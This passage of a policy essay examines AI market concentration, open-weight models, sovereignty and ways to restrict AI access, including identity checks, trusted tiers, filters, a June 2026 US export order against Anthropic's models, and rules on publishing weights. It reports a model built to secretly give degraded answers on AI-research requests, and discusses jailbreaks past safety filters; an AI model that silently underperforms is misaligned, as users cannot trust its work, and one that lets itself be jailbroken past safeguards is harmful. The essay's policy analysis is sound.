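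This market is very concentrated by the usual standard. American competition authorities add up the squares of the companies' market shares and treat a total above 1,800 as high. Even if the three providers shared their 88% equally, the total would be about 2,580. But the 88% figure probably leaves out most of the models that companies run on their own servers, so it doesn't show how much of all AI work depends on these providers. A firm that can switch between the three is also much better off than one with a single supplier.

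Kostanyan warns that a flaw or an outage at one provider would spread to every business built on its models. He compares this to the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world in 2024. Open weights help with outages, since each hospital's copy runs separately, but they help less with flaws, because every hospital that runs the same model has the same flaws.

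Governments fear that another state will cut them off, especially since an American export order interrupted access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Uren describes how sellers took advantage of the interruption. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Such models take longer than that to build, so both projects must have been under way already, but the order gave their developers a strong argument for them.

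*American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that in February delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration on AI sovereignty, which they defined as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri, who wrote the paper, recommend that the United States offer open-weight models to countries willing to accept weaker performance in return for local control. They also warn that keeping everything at home can make a country more vulnerable. The United Arab Emirates' own rules on where data must be kept, for example, limited the use of backups abroad when Iranian strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres in the region.

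Government-backed AI projects are a long way from "complete independence." *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 139 of them in 56 jurisdictions. Of the 23 that build on a disclosed existing model, five use Alibaba's Qwen, including the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think. Those five rely on Alibaba for the next version of Qwen.

That supply now looks less certain. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters reported in July that China's commerce ministry had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options went as far as barring public release. Beijing published draft export controls in October. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Chilukuri treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights and considers what it means for AI sovereignty. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*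 (2026) says the draft signals that Beijing could stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness against control.

The Centre for Future Generations warns Europeans that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models would replace one dependency with another. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the release of free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy, because Chinese companies can give away the weights and then sell the equipment and services around them. These warnings are fair, but dependence on a closed model is worse because its provider can stop a ministry's work immediately, while an open-weight publisher can only withhold its next model, which leaves the ministry time to find another.

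Civil-liberties groups worry more about surveillance. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident planning a protest. If she asks a hosted model for help, its provider can read her plans. The authorities can then demand them from the company, or a spy inside it can steal them. A hosted model may also require a credit card from an acceptable bank, which many people under authoritarian governments don't have. In *Openness in AI development* (2026), Franco Giandana Gigena of the digital rights group Access Now more broadly presents openness as a path to long-term independence that gives people more say over the AI they use.

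Scanlon and Chilukuri describe confidential computing, which lets a customer use a model on a cloud company's machines without the company seeing the data. Gladstein therefore goes too far when he calls open weights the only way for a dissident to use AI without exposing herself to the regime. But confidential computing costs extra, and the company can still close the account. A local model doesn't protect the dissident completely either, because the police can seize her laptop. Gladstein also admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the AI assistants that activists need. A laptop may be powerful enough, since the Human Rights Foundation says fully local assistants became possible by May 2026.

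### Whether a lagging model can still check power

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the race between the leading developers matters less to many countries if open models stay competitive. But research automation might leave open models far behind. If they fell two years behind the leaders' internal systems, they would still protect some but not all of what their supporters care about.

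Privacy and continuity would survive, so the clinic could carry on as before. The Jamestown Foundation notes that a state with its own copy of the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and a two-year lag would not change that. The dissident would also be safe from the provider, as long as her model was good enough for her work.

Open models would put a looser limit on prices. At present they limit them quite effectively. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 close to the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Palladium explains part of the difference: research and training can take up over half of a leading developer's spending on compute, and a company that merely hosts somebody else's open model avoids those costs. But the most that a customer will pay for a better model depends on how much better it is:

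highest price = cost of using the open model + extra value of the better model's work

Suppose the best hosted model does a job worth $100 to the software firm, and an open model does a worse job worth $80 at a cost of $10. The firm will pay up to $30 for the hosted model. If the gap widens until the open model's work is worth only $30, the firm will pay up to $80. Competition between the hosted providers might keep the actual price lower, but the open model would no longer do much to limit it.

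Independent study would lose some of its value too. Researchers can examine the inside of a published model and test claims about how such systems work, which Kostanyan considers essential for verifying safety. If published models lagged by two years, researchers would be studying something like the leaders' systems of two years ago. They might learn a lot about hidden loyalties in general, for example, but be unable to tell whether the newest closed model has one.

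Users of a lagging model can automate their own research, but they can't match the leader, who does the same with a better model. A state that relies on a lagging model can't defend itself on equal terms against an attacker who has the stronger one, as in the earlier example of software flaws. A lagging model also can't give its users equal influence if the stronger model is better at planning a campaign, preparing for negotiations or persuading voters.

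Whether open-weight models can check power depends on who holds it. They protect a clinic from a provider that raises prices or changes its terms. They might also help a country's institutions resist a small group that has only ordinary AI. They would do little against a group with exclusive access to much stronger systems. Supporters of open weights who most fear such a group need the gap between open models and the strongest systems to stay small, and publishing last year's models won't achieve that by itself.

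### A few supervised companies or many holders

Some people accept that concentration is dangerous but still prefer it to wide distribution. A government can inspect five companies, but not everyone who has downloaded a model. It also knows whom to stop if one of the five does something dangerous, whereas it may not know who is responsible if someone does the same with published weights.

The argument for limiting dangerous models to a few holders is strong for harms that a single user can cause, such as an engineered pandemic. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is about 3% with three holders and about 63% with a hundred. A coup, however, works only if nobody else can stop it, so it becomes harder when there are more holders of equally strong systems, provided they don't work together. Wide distribution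 therefore increases the danger from misuse but reduces the danger from domination, and how many holders people want will depend on which danger they expect.

Concentrating AI in a few companies is also safer only if someone actually supervises them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. In 2026 the leading companies still decided most of what outsiders could see, as METR's redacted assessment showed. Better rules could change that, but a government that controls five companies' models could use them against its own opponents. Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as well as company executives. Even an honest government answers to its own citizens, and the foreign customers who lost access to Claude in June had no vote in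 the country that gave the order.

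## Restricting who may use hosted models

A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, reserve some abilities for people it trusts, block certain requests and search its records for signs of misuse. A government can also forbid the company to serve some people without a licence. All of these measures stop some misuse but also hinder honest users, sometimes many of them.

### Identity checks

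A provider can run know-your-customer checks, as banks do, by asking customers to prove who they are and explain what they want the model for. Without these checks, someone whose account the provider has closed can open another in minutes with a new email address. The provider also has to know who its customers are before it can trust some more than others.

Identity checks take some privacy from honest users. A dissident planning a protest would have to put her name to her requests. Other people would be shut out because they have no documents that an American company would accept. The checks also cost money. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the technology industry expects the bill's stricter identity checks to raise compliance costs.

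People get around the checks with false or borrowed identities, as they did in the distillation campaigns. A provider may also know only who bought access, such as a hospital, and not which employee is typing a request. Nationality is even harder to check, because an internet address shows only roughly where someone is, not their citizenship.

### Tiers of trusted users

Once a provider knows its customers, it can give some of them more than others. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulators to make that decision instead of developers. They sort AI systems into three tiers:

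| Tier | Meant for | Who gets access | Weights | Records of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Open | None needed |
| 2. Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registered users, with stricter checks for stronger systems | Open or restricted | Who used the system and how |
| 3. Frontier | The most demanding and consequential work | Vetted organisations | Not available for download | Full records |

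A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, on autonomy, on how much damage it could do in its field, and on its declared purpose together with the evidence that it is safe. The highest rating decides the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

A tutoring system for schools rates 1 for purpose. If tests show that it could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, it rates 3 for capability and goes into tier 3. A developer therefore can't get a dangerous system into a lower tier by calling it educational.

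The rule is less convincing on autonomy. A system that works for long periods with little supervision moves towards tier 3 even if its abilities are modest. The software firm's coding agents work like this, and anyone can turn a downloaded model into such an agent by connecting it to tools. The same weights could therefore belong in tier 2 or tier 3, depending on what software the user adds later.

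Toh and Jain don't give the test scores that would separate the tiers, and would leave national AI safety institutes and an international standards body to set them. They concede that their plan concentrates ability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish strong weights anyway.

OpenAI and Anthropic already run access tiers, but these mostly restrict particular abilities, so the public can use a leading model for nearly everything except a few dangerous subjects. Toh and Jain's top tier, read literally, would shut the public out of such a model altogether. In September 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It has kept the same division for version 5.2. OpenAI's programme for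 Astra likewise held back only the strongest hacking abilities.

Trusted access disadvantages people who do legitimate work in the dangerous subjects but don't belong to an approved organisation, such as independent security researchers. An approved organisation can also have a dishonest employee or lose a password, which would give an attacker the version with the fewest safeguards.

### Filters and monitoring

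A provider that sells a model to the public relies heavily on filters. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set its classifiers, the AI systems that screen requests, to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier models.

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 2% of the rest. It will block 99 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, or roughly 200 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Many of those 20,000 will come from security staff and biologists, because their ordinary work most resembles an attack.

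People also use jailbreaks to get past filters. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only unlock requests inside the safety margin, from narrow ones, which unlock a single harmful ability, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. By the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though Anthropic thought somebody probably would in time.

Hacking requests are especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A software firm has good reason to ask a model to "find and fix the flaws in this program," but an attacker could use the same answer to locate those flaws.

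Monitoring for patterns across many requests can catch someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking steps or spreads distillation over hundreds of accounts, but it requires the provider to keep records. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it requires customers' data to be kept for 30 days with Fable, and admits that this hurts it with customers. A hospital that has promised patients not to leave their records with anyone else couldn't use the model to summarize them on those terms.

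Monitoring usually detects misuse after the model has answered. This is early enough to stop distillation, because copying a model takes a very large number of answers and the provider can close the accounts before the copying is complete. Monitoring does little against someone who needed only one working piece of attack code and already has it.

### The June 2026 directive

Unlike the other tools, a government licence also binds the provider, so it can stop a company from selling a model it wrongly believes to be safe. The United States first used export controls this way in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

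On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

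The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Its older models stayed available.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable 5's filters. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

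Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a program and fix its flaws. After two weeks of tests, it reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play the finding down. But if it was right, attackers could get from Moonshot whatever the order kept from them.

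Defenders lost access to the models as well. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked him whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

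The order also barred foreign nationals at Anthropic from using the models they had helped to build. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American developers were born abroad. The order exempted citizens and permanent residents, so it would have affected fewer people than that figure suggests. But as Rozenshtein warned, it could still have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the filters.

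On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again to its own foreign staff and to more than 100 approved companies and institutions, including their foreign employees (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

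The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, so legitimate users were still affected after the order ended. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its research.

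War on the Rocks blames much of the trouble on the lack of a trusted, standard process for evaluating a jailbreak claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Amazon's method would score very low on added ability. A rating like that might have led the government to ask for a better filter while the model stayed on sale.

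On 12 June, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Even with such a process, an American licence can't stop Moonshot from selling or publishing a model in China.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually to restrict dealings with particular customers. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but his order applied equally to Canadians.

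Whether he had the authority depends partly on whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the model itself does not go to Paris. For foreigners inside the United States, the government has to rely on the idea of a "deemed export". If an American company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country.

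A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology. In 2016 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology to anyone. Anthropic's customers send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. The article calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model. The government's case is stronger for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights.

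The bureau's past advice on cloud services also counts against it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled items. Congress would hardly need to pass it if the bureau already had that power. The bill was still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Its sponsors are mainly concerned with Chinese companies' use of American chips, but in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, IAPS expects that it could also affect how the bureau treats access to AI models.

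The government's most promising reply is based on distillation. If a Chinese developer can rebuild many of Claude's abilities from its answers, then sharing the answers might amount to sharing the technology. The Harvard article responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rule on deemed exports covers source code and expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

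This comparison works well for ordinary customers, since nobody could rebuild Claude from a clinic's summaries. It is weaker for a company that collects 151 million exchanges, as Anthropic accuses Alibaba of doing. But a rule against that conduct would restrict bulk collection, whereas the June order also covered a single question from a Canadian accountant.

Rozenshtein considers the government's legal position at least plausible and suggests another argument for it. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled goods, and some of a model's answers, such as code for a cyberattack, might fit that definition. This argument would avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. The Harvard article replies that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and never said which controlled goods their answers would help anyone make. He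 also restricted access to answers the models had not yet written, which again looks like potential access.

Sanctions law is another possibility, since the Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But that law exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for a client, but her concern is reasonable, because the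 government could send another such letter at any time, and the recipient would probably comply first and argue afterwards, as Anthropic did.

Even if answering a prompt counts as an export, it is unclear who must prevent illegal exports. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that many developers want the duty to fall mainly on users, because the technology stays in the United States. If it falls on providers, they will need to routinely check users' nationalities, including those of their business customers' employees.

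### Limits on AI research

Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with frontier AI research, a use unrelated to weapons. According to the documentation that Willison quotes, the limits covered requests such as building pre-training systems, spreading training over many computers and designing AI chips. Anthropic presented the limits as a way to enforce its terms of service, which already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models.

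Users who asked Fable 5 about hacking would see that the weaker Opus 4.8 had taken over, but those who asked about pre-training would get a worse answer from Fable 5 without noticing. Anthropic said it could weaken these answers by altering the user's prompt, by fine-tuning only a small part of the model, or by using steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works. It expected the limits to affect 0.03% of traffic, most of which came from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

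Secrecy makes a filter harder to beat, because a user who gets a refusal can reword the request until it works, while one who gets a mediocre answer may never suspect anything. But it is unfair to honest users. A researcher whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea was bad or the model had secretly weakened the code. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Many researchers protested, and Anthropic walked the policy back.

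The estimate of 0.03% makes the restriction sound milder than it was. Very few organisations develop frontier models, so a provider could block all of their research with little effect on its total traffic. The restriction would also have applied to work that doesn't compete with anyone. A hospital that wants to fine-tune Amazon's Ergo on several servers needs some of the same code as a company training a rival to Claude, and neither has to tell the model what the code is for.

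Much of the work that speeds up AI research, such as fixing bugs and making programs run faster, looks like ordinary software engineering. Anthropic said the limits would not affect the vast majority of coding. A filter that narrow would still let competitors get much of the benefit of using Claude in their research, but a broader one would hamper thousands of firms that don't plan to build a frontier model.

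It would probably be easier to restrict such research by customer than by purpose. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and a provider could more easily find out which customers have them than guess what a piece of code is for. A developer could still get access through a subsidiary or a reseller. And if the provider's own staff kept access to the full model, Howard's objection that the rule lets the leader pull further ahead would still apply.

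A competitor that Anthropic turns away can also use another company's model or its own, so it loses only the difference in capability between Claude and the next best model it can get. While the leading developers' models are similarly capable, that difference is small, and a restriction by one provider would not slow anyone much. If automated research put one company far ahead, the same restriction would slow its competitors much more, and the company would have a stronger reason to impose it.

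## Restricting the publication and private use of weights

A provider can vet customers, filter requests and close accounts only because it alone holds the weights. A government that wants to limit a model's use can act before the developer publishes the weights. After that, it has to act through the people who store, host or run the copies. The table covers the stages from the chips that train a model to a user's own machine.

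| Control point | Who would enforce it | What they would need to know | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Export and industry regulators | Who has thousands of chips and what they train | Smuggling, rented chips abroad, distillation |
| Decision to publish | A regulator in the developer's country | How the finished model does on safety tests | Developers in other countries, theft |
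| Download sites | The site, on a government's order | Which files are copies of the model | Mirror sites, file sharing, renamed versions |
| Cloud companies | The company that hosts the model or rents out the server | Who the customer is and which model they run | Hosts abroad, customers who load their own files |
| Chips in use | Chip makers and export regulators | Where each chip is and how much work it does | Older chips, tampering |
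| Private machine | Police, or an employer on its own machines | Which files are on the disk | Most use leaves no outside trace |

### Before and after publication

Training a frontier model is hard to hide, because it takes thousands of chips running for weeks in buildings with large power supplies. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 that leading developers and cloud companies report such work to the government. The proposal covered training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The department never finalized it, and the executive order it depended on was revoked by President Trump in January 2025.

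Developers can also get chips secretly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, enough to repeat DeepSeek's training of V3 in about three weeks. Distillation also reduces the compute a follower needs.

The decision to publish is easier to control. A regulator has to deal with only one company, which is easy to find and has a business to lose. The regulator can order the company to wait until the finished model has been tested, and can forbid publication if the results are bad.

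Once a model's weights are published, the regulator has to deal with everyone who has a copy. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network, and Meta could not get them back. If 10,000 people download a model before a government bans it and 99% of them delete it, 100 people still have copies that work as well as the original. Any one of those people can share the model with the rest of the world.

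Controls on publication fail mainly because they don't bind foreign developers. An American regulator could stop Amazon from publishing the next Ergo, but could not stop Moonshot from publishing the next Kimi. Just Security warns that simply ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would shift the world towards Chinese models. This objection is strong against a unilateral ban but weaker against a short delay for testing.

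### Download sites, cloud hosts and private machines

A site such as Hugging Face can quickly remove the official copy of a model. Finding other copies is harder, since the site had more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Software can recognise an exact copy by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, but even slight fine-tuning or rounding of the weights changes that code. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another House committee, points out that people can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committee considers such a model much harder to trace than Huawei equipment.

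Cloud companies are the best remaining place to apply controls. A company that hosts Kimi K3 can use the same checks, records and filters as Anthropic. Stout, who wants the United States to drop export controls that don't work, thinks policymakers should pay more attention to firms that provide access to models. But a company that only rents out servers may know little more about a customer than who pays the bill. If the customer encrypts the work, the company can't see which model is running. A customer it turns away can also rent from a company in another country.

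Police would have to find the weights on a private computer, and they would normally need a reason to search it first. Unless having the file were itself a crime, they would also need to show misuse. The file alone would not show this, because a clinic that summarises records with Kimi K3 and a gang that writes attack code with it hold identical copies. To catch the gang by its use of the model, the authorities would need software on people's computers that reported what they ran. A ban with penalties would still work on the clinic, which is audited and could lose its licence, but it would work much less well on the gang.

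### American law and the dispute over Chinese models

The United States does not require a licence to publish weights. It came closest in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of AI chips and models. The rule would have required companies to get a licence before sending many foreign customers the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, so a developer that needed a licence to send a model to a customer in India could have published its weights online without one.

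The Commerce Department exempted open models because American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public, and because it judged that the models' benefits outweighed their risks at the time. The Trump administration withdrew the whole rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying.

A ban on publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. It is harder to argue that weights are speech, because nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code.

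In 2026 the argument in Washington was mostly about Chinese models. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Kimi K3 came out a month later, and within a week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened its makers and others with sanctions (*US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, SiliconANGLE, 2026).

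The Entity List probably wouldn't keep Americans away from a published model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) says a listing would have effectively banned American companies from using the models without a licence. But Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, was already on the list when Hugging Face's staff ran its GLM-5.2 during the July break-in. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Treasury sanctions could do more, because they can forbid Americans to pay a company or do business with it. They would probably deter most American cloud companies from hosting Kimi. However, a court might decide that the exemption for "informational materials" covers free, published weights.

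In its July open letter, the industry urged Washington not to restrict open-weight AI, in response to talk of such measures. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell closed models, leaving Anthropic isolated among the leading developers. In a passage Willison quotes, the signatories place distillation in "a long tradition of learning from" existing technology. They ask for targeted legal and commercial remedies where distillation goes too far.

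Nvidia and Anthropic both oppose blanket bans and want regulators to deal with specific risks. Nvidia has a commercial reason to defend open weights, since anyone who runs a model needs chips. Amodei argues in Anthropic's statement that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect his company from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would act earlier, by keeping powerful chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory safety tests, which he concedes would have to be global and include China.

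Nvidia and Anthropic have opposing interests in chip sales to China. In August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China any powerful chips.

An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says the industry's campaign went too far the other way. It says developers should reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish their weights. This is sensible, but, like Amodei's mandatory tests, it could keep more open-weight models off the market, since their developers can't rely on monitoring.

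*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026) reports that new sanctions that month hit five Chinese firms linked to the former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets; these sanctions were not about open models.

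The government has put its strictest limits on its own computers. A Department of Homeland Security order that became public in October requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have, but it does not affect private computers. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek, allows agencies to request exceptions, and excludes national security systems. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) describes tracking those other companies' products as a major problem.

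One of the department's reasons was that DeepSeek sends data to servers in China, according to Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026). That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, but not its weights, which an agency can run on its own offline server. The department's concern about possible malware applies to both the app and the weights. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

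Current proposals would make Chinese models easier to trace or less attractive:

- The House committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, as Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports.
- The administration has discussed making companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, disclose this on their websites. The Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.
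- A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

The committees also want the government to buy American developers' open-weight products and give those developers access to government computers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, the routing service, were all Chinese. A good American alternative would probably do more to change that than a notice on Airbnb's website. But it would not reduce misuse, because an attacker can use an American model just as well. The committees' example of misuse is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, and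 no rule for American businesses would have prevented them.

### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, including a foreign company that posts weights on a public site. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight developers may skip the documentation if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, but the other two requirements still apply.

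Under European Commission guidelines, a developer loses the exemption if its licence bars commercial use or restricts users above a certain size. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Models released under those licences may therefore have to meet the full requirements.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A common approximation is:

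training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training DeepSeek's V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and would cross the threshold at 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than V3 used. Moonshot therefore probably has to meet the same requirements as Anthropic, which include testing the model for serious risks, reducing them and reporting serious incidents.

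The Commission can fine a provider or ask it to withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal would take Kimi K3 off Moonshot's page, but a recall could not remove the copies on European servers.

Another gap, which Gomes identifies, is that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute. Gomes notes that the EU's revised product liability rules fill part of the gap, because a business that deploys a modified model can be liable for harm from it. An anonymous person who posts a version without safeguards faces much less risk of being held liable.

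### China's draft controls

China's government could probably control publication more easily than any other, since most of the strongest open-weight developers are under its authority. So far it has encouraged them. Webster quotes Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 to "encourage open source and openness", but points out that Xi went on to demand security and control in the next part of the speech. Beijing evidently did not consider the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

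Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this. A dissident trying to reach many people in China already faces identity checks and surveillance, whatever model they use. Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could change it. Anyone can use a downloaded Chinese model to attack a Chinese bank, so the South Korean break-ins presumably interest Beijing too.

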